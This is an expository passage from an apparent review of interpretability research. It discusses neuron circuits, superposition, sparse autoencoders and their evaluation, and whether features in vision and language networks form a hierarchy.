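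Researchers had usually found small circuits with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. With integrated gradients, an older method of estimating contributions, circuits of autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. A newer method, RelP, eliminated this difference. RelP treats the nonlinear steps as linear when it estimates contributions, but Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

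This comparison weakens one argument for autoencoders, that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to form small circuits. Arora and colleagues report similar results for two Gemma models. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the model's activations. But subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the study used existing autoencoders, so other autoencoders might do better.

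### Why a small circuit can contain neurons with several meanings

A circuit shows which neurons matter for a task, but not what else those neurons respond to. Suppose a neuron activates on both plural subjects and chemical formulas. A verb agreement test with sentences about parents and secretaries would miss the response to formulas because it contains none. In this test, the neuron would seem to respond only to plurals, and removing it would damage verb agreement just as if it did.

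The number of neurons also suggests that they must take part in many tasks. If the model used 200 different neurons for each of 10,000 tasks, it would need 2 million neurons, over four times as many as it has. A neuron that detects plurals could serve many tasks with one meaning, so sharing doesn't prove that neurons are polysemantic. But it does mean that small circuits are compatible with neurons having either one meaning or several.

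In their second experiment, Arora and colleagues examined meanings more directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer. They hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

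Changing the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of the capital on most of 50 such questions. Huang and colleagues had failed to find this kind of single-neuron effect in GPT-2 XL, although they chose neurons and measured success differently.

The labels of individual neurons are less tidy than the group names. The label for the neuron that makes the model name a capital describes when it activates, on the word "is" in statements about state capitals, rather than what it does. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un". The researchers left the remaining 234 neurons out of the groups, although these also contributed to the answer. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses some neurons roughly as their group names suggest, but much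 weaker evidence that those neurons respond only to the named concept or that the groups include all the neurons that contribute. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Groups of neurons that activate together

If a single neuron has several meanings, the combination of neurons active at the same time may still have only one. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such combinations in the same activations that Arora and colleagues used. They arrange the activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token of text, and approximate it as

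A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z gives every neuron's weight in one group, and the method keeps only the largest weights. Each column of Y gives the amount of each group in one token. These amounts can't be negative, so the method has to build each token's activations by adding groups together. Y also shows directly which tokens a group came from, which helps in naming the group.

Shafran and colleagues used between 100 and 400 groups per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. A language model named each group from the tokens most strongly associated with it, then wrote five sentences about the named concept and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the groups matched the concept sentences better than the neutral ones. This test is easy to pass, since even a slightly better match counts, but the groups did about as well as features from large published autoencoders.

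They also tested whether amplifying each group changed what the model wrote when completing the words "I think that". A language model judged whether the text expressed the group's concept and remained fluent. The groups did better than autoencoder features and better than a method that uses labelled examples, which subtracts the average activations on ordinary text from those on text about the concept. The researchers tried several strengths in both directions and scored each feature by its best result, so the test shows what a group can do under favourable conditions.

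The groups of neurons for different weekdays share a core set, and each day adds some of its own. A core neuron is active for both Monday and Thursday, so someone who studied it alone could at best call it a weekday neuron. The additional neurons promote or suppress particular days. The label "Thursday" describes the combination of neurons, though each one may have an understandable role.

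## Can features spread across many neurons be recovered?

The weekday neurons in Llama 3.1 8B have a precise meaning only in combination. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions. If this is right, a polysemantic neuron contributes to several of these directions, and the meaningful features are present but don't line up with individual neurons. Researchers then need a method for finding them.

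### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

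h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every direction, which gives an estimate of each feature's value, and b adds a constant to each estimate. The loss is

Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the best solution is to give the m most important features perpendicular directions and drop the rest, much as principal component analysis would. The network with the ReLU does the same when most features are active at once. As the features become sparser, it starts to store extra ones, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line. A positive value along that line then represents one feature and a negative value represents the other. This fails only when both features are active and partly cancel out.

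With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, and all directions have length 1, the five dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0, but the two neighbours still seem slightly active, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Slightly longer directions and a negative b can remove this interference. With a length of 1.2 and a b of −0.45, the estimates are 0.99 for the active feature and 0 for the other four.

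The trick fails when several features are active together. If the first and third both have a value of 1, both are estimated at 0, and the second, which is absent, is estimated at 0.44. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. When each feature is active 5% of the time, only about 2% of inputs contain two or more, so the average error is smaller than if three features were left out altogether.

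Elhage and colleagues find that a toy model can switch abruptly between dropping a feature and storing it in superposition. They think it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and suspect that the neat geometric shapes are partly specific to the toy model.

A case from InceptionV1 suggests that something similar happens in practice. *Zoom In* describes a neuron that seems to detect only cars. The next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a pure car neuron. Someone who studied one of those dog neurons alone would find it polysemantic. But the network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, so the mixing isn't a failure to tell them apart. As in the toy model, sharing neurons does little harm if the two features rarely appear in the same place. This one example doesn't show how many polysemantic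 neurons arise this way.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The vector z has many more entries than x, often 32 times as many, but most of them are zero for any given input. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and together the columns form a dictionary. The autoencoder therefore rewrites x as a sum of a few directions from the dictionary, much as the search for word senses in embeddings did. Its loss is

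‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in z.

The second term should make the autoencoder find the right directions. Suppose the network represents a feature as (0.31, 0.95), and the dictionary contains that direction as well as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The autoencoder can reproduce the vector exactly by using the true direction with an activation of 1, or by using the other two with activations of 0.31 and 0.95. The total activity is 1 in the first case and 1.26 in the second, so the loss is lower for the true direction.

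The same penalty can also favour a wrong answer. If two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are usually active together, each at strength 1, the penalty is 2 when each has its own entry but only 1.41 when a single entry points halfway between them. The network's own features are not guaranteed to be the ones with the lowest penalty.

Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest entries of z for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

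*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early work with sparse autoencoders on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and that researchers then applied the method to models as large as GPT-4. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes the best-known feature, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's language model, Claude, in a 2024 study. When they pushed the activations far enough along this direction, Claude talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod notes that this kind of steering usually needs a higher activation than the feature would normally reach, and that it often breaks the model.

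Autoencoders also promised evidence about coverage, because a dictionary tries to account for everything in a layer.

### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each vector by adding together about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these vectors, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and about 20 active at a time, to match the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

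In the more realistic version of the data, the most common features were active in about 6% of vectors and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The reconstructions from all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which uses nested dictionaries) recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%.

The recovered features were almost all common ones, which partly explains why the reconstructions were so good. Given how often each feature occurs, the most common 9% account for nearly 60% of all activity, so finding them is enough to reproduce much of the data.

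That explanation doesn't work for the other version, in which every feature was equally common. In that version, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find the features, and the other three designs failed to use it. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative descriptions.

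Korznikov and colleagues argue that features should be even harder to recover from real activations than from their toy data, because real features are correlated and the toy features were independent. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. But the toy data may be unusually hard in another way, because it has about 20 active features for 100 dimensions. The autoencoders that the same researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B used 80 to 320 active features for 2,304 dimensions. Nobody knows the true number for Gemma, but if it is in that range, its features interfere with each other less.

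### Dictionaries that are partly random

On real activations, researchers have to judge a dictionary by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether these tests can distinguish a trained autoencoder from one that had little chance to learn. They made three restricted versions. The first had its dictionary directions fixed at random. The second had a random encoder, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and dictionary directions. In the third, the dictionary directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

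The probing test picks the single dictionary entry that best separates texts with a property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how accurately that entry predicts the property. The editing test transfers activations, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language spoken there as French. The table gives results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B.

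| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also tested interpretability by having one language model write a label for each entry and another use the label to guess which of 100 passages activated the entry. Half of the passages did. Accuracy was 0.87 for the partly random autoencoders and 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

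Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, which slightly overstates their results. Different versions of the baseline come closest on probing and editing, and no single version matches on everything. Across all their models and layers, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs of each, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

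The restricted versions are also less random than they sound. When only the directions are restricted, the encoder can still learn when each entry should activate, and the probing and interpretability tests depend only on that. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Requiring each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start also leaves it a lot of room to move. If r is the random start and f is a true feature perpendicular to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has practically no chance of containing a given feature's exact direction, but it can contain a good approximation.

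Tightening the rule to 0.95 lowers the highest possible cosine with such a feature to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score only to 0.637. A dictionary may therefore pass these tests even when its directions are far from the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against autoencoders.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on randomly weighted versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. In many settings, the labels for the resulting entries scored about as well as those for a trained Pythia. This can happen because a random network still receives real text, and its activations still differ from one word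 to another. The label for an entry that activates only on "Wednesday" would score very well even if the network had learned nothing about weekdays. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract an entry is and using random networks as a control.

### Do different runs find the same features?

If a dictionary lists the features a network really uses, training the autoencoder again should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeated the training with the same model and data but different random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders were less consistent across runs than the older ReLU design, though they reconstructed activations better. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a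 dictionary as a useful way to break up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a different seed and a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, and looked for every entry of one dictionary in the other 95. An entry counted as found in another dictionary if some direction in that dictionary had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of entries turned up in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. These figures are more encouraging than the earlier 30%, but the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ.

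The entries that turned up almost everywhere also mattered most for reconstruction and prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of these stable entries from the reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They then removed four times as many unstable entries, because those activate less often. Removing the unstable entries still harmed prediction and reconstruction much less. The labels for unstable entries were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable entries and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%.

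This answers part of the objection, since the runs differ mostly in entries that have little effect. But those entries have little effect partly because they are rarely active. In the toy data, too, autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones. A rare feature can matter a great deal on the few inputs where it is active, and an average over ordinary text would hide that.

Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable entries aren't just noise. Suppose a network represents something in a plane, as some models do with the days of the week. Activations in z can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs at least three directions to cover a plane. One run might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so none match even though both sets cover the same plane.

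Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Those 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the unstable directions from different runs also lay largely in the same region. But that region takes up roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for stable directions, so it is much less confined than a plane. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove that every unstable direction arises this way.

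Their best evidence comes from a control in which they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable entries fell sharply, although many entries still got good labels. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which label scores failed to do. In the dictionaries for the trained GPT-2, however, about 8% of entries remained unstable even after 10 billion tokens of training. Pooling entries from several runs and keeping the most stable ones produced a more consistent dictionary that reconstructed activations almost as well.

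### Good reconstruction comes first

The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens or more, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but the dictionaries of learned features for Gemma 2 2B were not.

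| Training tokens | BatchTopK features matching the reference | ReLU features matching the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Here a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the dictionary direction. If both only have to point to the same partner in the reference, BatchTopK's share at 5 million tokens rises from 2% to 67%. But such partners can mean quite different things. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the smaller run had a label about cancer and medical research, while the one from the reference had a label about mathematical expressions and code. The features in a very similar pair had nearly the same label, about comparative adjectives followed by "than".

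Of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, two have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement may come from that shared starting point. The researchers also don't report how well two full-size runs with different seeds agree, so it is unclear how much of the remaining mismatch more data could remove.

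Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries must converge with enough data under several conditions, including that training gets close to the best possible loss and that all the best solutions contain the same features, in any order. The plane in the earlier example violates the second of these conditions because several sets of directions can describe it equally well.

### Do the features affect the output?

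A feature can be reproducible without the model using it. To test whether the model uses a feature, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) first uses the weights to predict which tokens each dictionary direction makes more likely. The prediction comes from the dot product of the direction with the model's output vectors. For one direction in Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens included "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". In the two Gemma models, about a quarter of directions had a coherent set of top tokens, though this share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection.

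They then removed such entries one at a time, using the text that activated each most strongly, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. As a control, they removed another entry of matched size that was active at the same position but had no coherent set of tokens. In eight layers each of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing the tested entry had a larger effect than removing the control in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the tested entries and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

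Part of this result follows from how Liu and Deng picked the entries. A direction that points towards the output vector for "ice" will raise the logit for "ice" unless later layers cancel it, so removing the direction should lower that logit. The experiment confirms that later layers usually don't cancel the effect. It tests only entries tied to particular tokens, at their strongest activations, and doesn't show what the other three quarters of the entries do.

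### When the dictionary is wrong

Autoencoders can miss features that are present, so their failures don't establish that networks have no meaningful directions to find, as critics sometimes infer. The toy data were built with 3,200 features, and BatchTopK found three of them. Someone who had only that dictionary might have concluded that the activations contained almost no stable features. TopK's dictionary would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

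A readable dictionary also doesn't show that training produced the features in it, because well-labelled entries appear even when the network's weights are random. Either conclusion needs evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary. Ablating neurons in Llama 3.1 8B provided some such evidence, showing without an autoencoder that small circuits account for verb agreement.

The evidence from autoencoders on coverage remains weak. The fully trained dictionary for Gemma 2 2B left about 15% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows whether that remainder is noise or features the autoencoder missed. The explained 85% doesn't measure how much a person can understand either, since a dictionary whose directions had to stay near random starting points explained 79%.

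## Are later features built from earlier ones?

In the hierarchical account, later layers build parts from edges and objects from parts, but an autoencoder describes the features of only one layer at a time.

The idea that later features are built from earlier ones comes from studies of the brain. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of cell in the cat's visual cortex. Simple cells respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle and place, while complex cells respond to the same angle over a range of places. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that complex cells combine the outputs of simple ones. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, a neural network from 1980, alternates layers modelled on simple and complex cells. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) recounts that computer vision researchers widely adopted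 this organisation, and that it became the usual picture of convolutional networks.

In a plain network, later features must be built from earlier ones. Each layer receives only the output of the layer below, so a fifth-layer neuron can only detect things by combining fourth-layer neurons. But it takes evidence to show that features become more abstract with depth, and that the network builds nameable features out of other nameable features in a way that makes sense, such as a car out of wheels and windows.

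### Projecting activations back to the image

The best-known pictures of a feature hierarchy come from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on ImageNet and developed a way to show which part of an image caused a given activation.

The method keeps that activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, is the hardest to reverse because it discards the value's position. Zeiler and Fergus therefore recorded these positions during the forward pass and used them to put the values back. They also applied the ReLU again at each layer and used flipped versions of the network's filters. The result looks like a fragment of the original image in which the parts that contributed most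 to the activation stand out.

They did this for the nine strongest activations of each neuron they examined. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to sort photographs from a different collection, Caltech-256, into its 256 categories.

| Layer | Examples of what activates its neurons | Accuracy on Caltech-256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Corners, edges combined with colours | 39.6% |
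| 3 | Mesh patterns, text | 46.0% |
| 4 | Dog faces, birds' legs | 51.3% |
| 5 | Keyboards, whole dogs in various poses | 65.6% |

Accuracy was 24.6% for the first layer and 71.7% for the seventh. Information about objects evidently becomes easier to read out with depth, which is evidence that the features contain this information. The pictures add some evidence that the features become more complex. The projections can also correct a misleading first impression. The image patches that most activated one fifth-layer neuron seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

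However, the recorded positions come from the image itself, so the projection of a dog photograph will tend to look like a dog. The method also depends on max pooling, and *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that in a network without it, the method failed to produce recognisable structure for the higher layers. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) says that the interpretation of such pictures is subjective and usually rests on inspection by the method's inventors. Zeiler and Fergus made one check that doesn't rely on how the projection looks. When they covered the part of a photograph that appeared in the projection, such as a dog's face, the neuron's activity dropped sharply, though they show this for only three photographs.

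None of this shows how the network detects a dog face. A fourth-layer dog-face neuron might combine third-layer detectors for eyes and noses, or detectors for several kinds of fur texture, and the pictures could look the same in either case.

### Reading a circuit from the weights

Olah and colleagues examined the weights to see whether later features are built from earlier ones. They call a group of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. The simplest circuit they describe in InceptionV1 builds curve detectors mainly from cruder curve detectors and line detectors in the previous layer.

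A curve detector has a 5-by-5 grid of weights for each kind of neuron in the previous layer, with one weight for each position in a small window. Here is a simplified grid, with invented numbers, that connects an early detector of arches to a later detector of larger arches:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
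| Row 2 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Rows 3 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weights form an arch. If the image contains an arch in the right place, the early detector is active at all five positions with positive weights. If its activation is 2 at each position, the later neuron receives 5 × 2 × 1 = 10. An arch that covers only the top three positions gives 6.

A second grid connects the later neuron to an early detector of curves that bend the other way, with a weight of −1 at the same five positions. This grid helps keep the neuron from responding to busy textures. If a texture activates both early detectors at a strength of 2 everywhere, the first grid contributes 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 and the second contributes −10, so the total is −1.2 and the ReLU turns it into 0. Without the second grid, the neuron would respond to the texture almost as strongly as to a real arch.

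The real weights follow this pattern for every pair of early and later detectors with similar orientations, and the pattern rotates with the orientation. When the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that the early detector matches better. This much regularity would be hard to explain if the neurons had nothing to do with curves. It is also evidence that the network uses the early detectors, since the later neurons depend on them as we would expect from their names.

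The larger circuits detect objects. One neuron in a middle layer has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors at the bottom, so it responds to cars. Its response depends on how these parts are arranged, whereas BagNets ignore arrangement.

InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads spans four layers. One set of neurons detects heads facing left, a mirrored set detects heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Neurons in the circuit's last layer are excited by both sets, so they respond to a head facing either way. Neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have used a cruder method, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and they were somewhat surprised that training produced this solution.

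This evidence is less complete than the evidence for curves. Parts of the head also influence the final neurons through more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways, and the essay doesn't measure how much each route contributes. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights, but had not reported such a test when they published the essay.

### Finding circuits automatically

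Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so later researchers have tried to automate it. The method in *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts with one image and picks the neurons whose response to it is in the top 1% of their responses to all images. It then sets one of these neurons to zero and measures how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. It keeps a link if the fall is unusually large and the two neurons also share enough of the images that activate them most. It repeats these steps from each newly linked neuron until no more links qualify.

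For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones that Kwon and colleagues describe as sky, flags and a clock. To test whether such circuits matter, they removed all the circuits' neurons for each of 100 images and compared the effect on the network's average logit with the effect of removing the same number of other neurons.

| Neurons removed | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
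| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.17 | 20.94 |
| Those in the circuits | 6.41 | 12.93 |
| Random neurons | 15.66 | 19.03 |
| Neurons outside the circuits | 16.12 | 19.93 |

The circuits contain neurons that the network needs for these images. But the method starts from neurons that respond strongly to the image, and removing those would probably do more damage than removing random ones even if the links between them were wrong. Kwon and colleagues got better evidence about the links by removing individual links in ResNet-50's last block, strongest first, and performance fell steadily.

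The requirement for shared top images is also a problem because it discards even strong links between neurons that respond to different things, as a part and a whole often do. Wheels appear on bicycles and trolleys as well as cars, so a wheel detector and a car detector might share few of their top images. The remaining links will often follow one concept from layer to layer. In a circuit for a peacock, for example, early neurons respond to broad areas of blue, later ones to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. The circuits for the scoreboard and another photograph even repeat channels, including channel 861 in four successive blocks. ResNet-50 copies each channel forward from block to block, so a link between a channel and itself in a later block may reflect little more than this copying.

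### Syntax before semantics

Language models have no obvious equivalent of edges and objects, but linguists have long divided sentence analysis into steps, from parts of speech to meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" trained probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT without changing the model. For each task, it first gave a probe only the word embeddings, then added the first layer, then the second, and so on, and recorded how much each layer improved the score. Suppose the score is 70 with embeddings alone, 80 with one layer, 85 with two and 85 with three. The gains are 10, 5 and 0, so the average layer, weighted by gain, is (1 × 10 + 2 × 5)/15, or 1.33. As a second measure, the paper let a probe use all the layers at once and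 recorded which layers the probe gave the most weight.

On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version of BERT gave the same general order.

The order in which features appear is clearer than the layers where they appear. For most tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the probes gave the most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can classify from shallow statistics. Some tasks about meaning had no clear location because the gains were spread across nearly every layer.

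The easy examples also make the order harder to interpret. The probes got 89% of parts of speech right from the word embeddings alone, whereas coreference often connects words that are far apart. A task's average layer could therefore reflect how much context the task needs rather than a progression from grammar to meaning. Even such a progression wouldn't show that BERT computes meaning *from* grammar, because information about meaning could become readable later without depending on the grammatical information. Testing for that dependence would require deleting the grammatical information in an early layer and checking whether the information about meaning disappears from later ones.

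Individual sentences also depart from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classify "toronto" as a place. Once they identify it as the thing that someone smoked, they reclassify it as an organisation, here a sports team. Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use higher-level information to revise lower-level decisions, which couldn't happen if each level depended only on the levels below it. They selected this sentence and a few others for being ambiguous, so the example shows that such revisions happen but not how often.

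### Removing and shuffling layers

If each layer built new features from those in the layer before, removing one layer should ruin all the later features. Veit and colleagues tested this on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer version of VGG reduced performance to chance, but removing almost any one block of layers from a 110-layer residual network made no noticeable difference.

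Each block in a residual network adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

Removing the first block deletes f₁, but the second still receives y₀. Information can go through each block or around it, so two blocks give four paths, and the 54 blocks in this network give 2⁵⁴. Removing one block leaves half of them. Veit and colleagues argue that the network behaves like a collection of many shallower networks that don't depend strongly on each other. They also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, which puts later operations before earlier ones, and found that the error rose gradually.

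This is strong evidence against the idea that each block is a separate level, but the network could still have a coarser hierarchy. Removing ten blocks raised the error from 6.1% to about 20%, and removing twenty severely damaged performance. The individual blocks that mattered most were those that reduce the image's resolution, which divide the network into stages. The researchers didn't shuffle these blocks, and swapped only blocks with compatible dimensions, so the experiment didn't test the effect of swapping stages.

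Veit and colleagues also found that almost all of the training signal travelled along paths through 5 to 17 blocks. They call these paths relatively shallow, but at two layers per block they contain 10 to 34 layers, more than the whole network in which Zeiler and Fergus saw features progress from corners to dogs. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten functions side by side in each block made about as many errors on CIFAR-10 as a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters (6.42%, against 6.37% or 6.61% depending on the design). Great depth may therefore be unnecessary, but 14 layers are still plenty for edges, parts and objects. Littwin and Wolf (2016) find in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that the paths that matter become longer during training.

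### Several layers for one level

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) offers a way to reconcile these results with a hierarchy. It proposes that the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the other blocks in the stage refine it. A new level begins only with the next stage. On this view, removing or swapping blocks within a stage does little harm because the next block still receives a slightly worse estimate of the same features.

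One neuron in the first stage of a 50-layer residual network kept roughly the same meaning across blocks but became more selective. Of the nine image patches that activated it most in the first block, three showed light sources and six showed shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections.

Greff and colleagues also tested the theory on 5,000 images. If the blocks in a stage all estimate the same features, their errors should average zero and shrink from block to block. Both held in the first three stages, while the fourth seemed to underestimate its features. But this test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the true value of a feature is unknown and the natural substitute is the output of the stage's last block. Even random additions, which refine nothing, would seem to converge on that output. If each of four blocks added +1 or −1 at random, the typical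 distance from the final value would fall from 1.73 after the first block to 1 after the third.

The evidence supports a looser version of the standard account. Later stages of a vision network tend to respond to more complex things than earlier ones, and in a few cases researchers have traced how the simpler features combine. But one level of the hierarchy may take many layers to compute, and some information skips levels altogether. Greff and colleagues note that a standard deep learning textbook already said the computation can be much deeper than the hierarchy of concepts.

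### Composed features without names

Even a perfect hierarchy wouldn't guarantee meaningful features, because every neuron in a plain network combines earlier ones, including when the weights are random. A neuron could add half of a wheel detector's output to half of a floppy-ear detector's and subtract some of a blue-sky detector's. It probably wouldn't represent anything we could name, although each of its inputs does. The dog neurons into which InceptionV1 mixes its car feature are a real example, even though a sensible circuit computes the car feature itself.

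A few well-understood circuits don't show that the rest of the network can be understood the same way. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published the circuits research, and Olah and colleagues chose their examples partly because they were striking. The circuits they traced also have many small weights whose role they don't understand, and these can add up. If a neuron has ten understood inputs with a weight of 1 and 200 others with a weight of 0.05, both groups contribute 10 when every input has an activation of 1. For the curve detectors, the version with weights set by hand suggests that the understood part accounts for most of their behavior. The essay reports no such reconstruction for the car or dog-head detectors.

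## Why would training produce a hierarchy of features?

Circuits that researchers have traced by hand show that training sometimes builds later features out of earlier ones, but they don't explain why. Training only reduces error on a task, and a wide network can do that while hardly changing its features.

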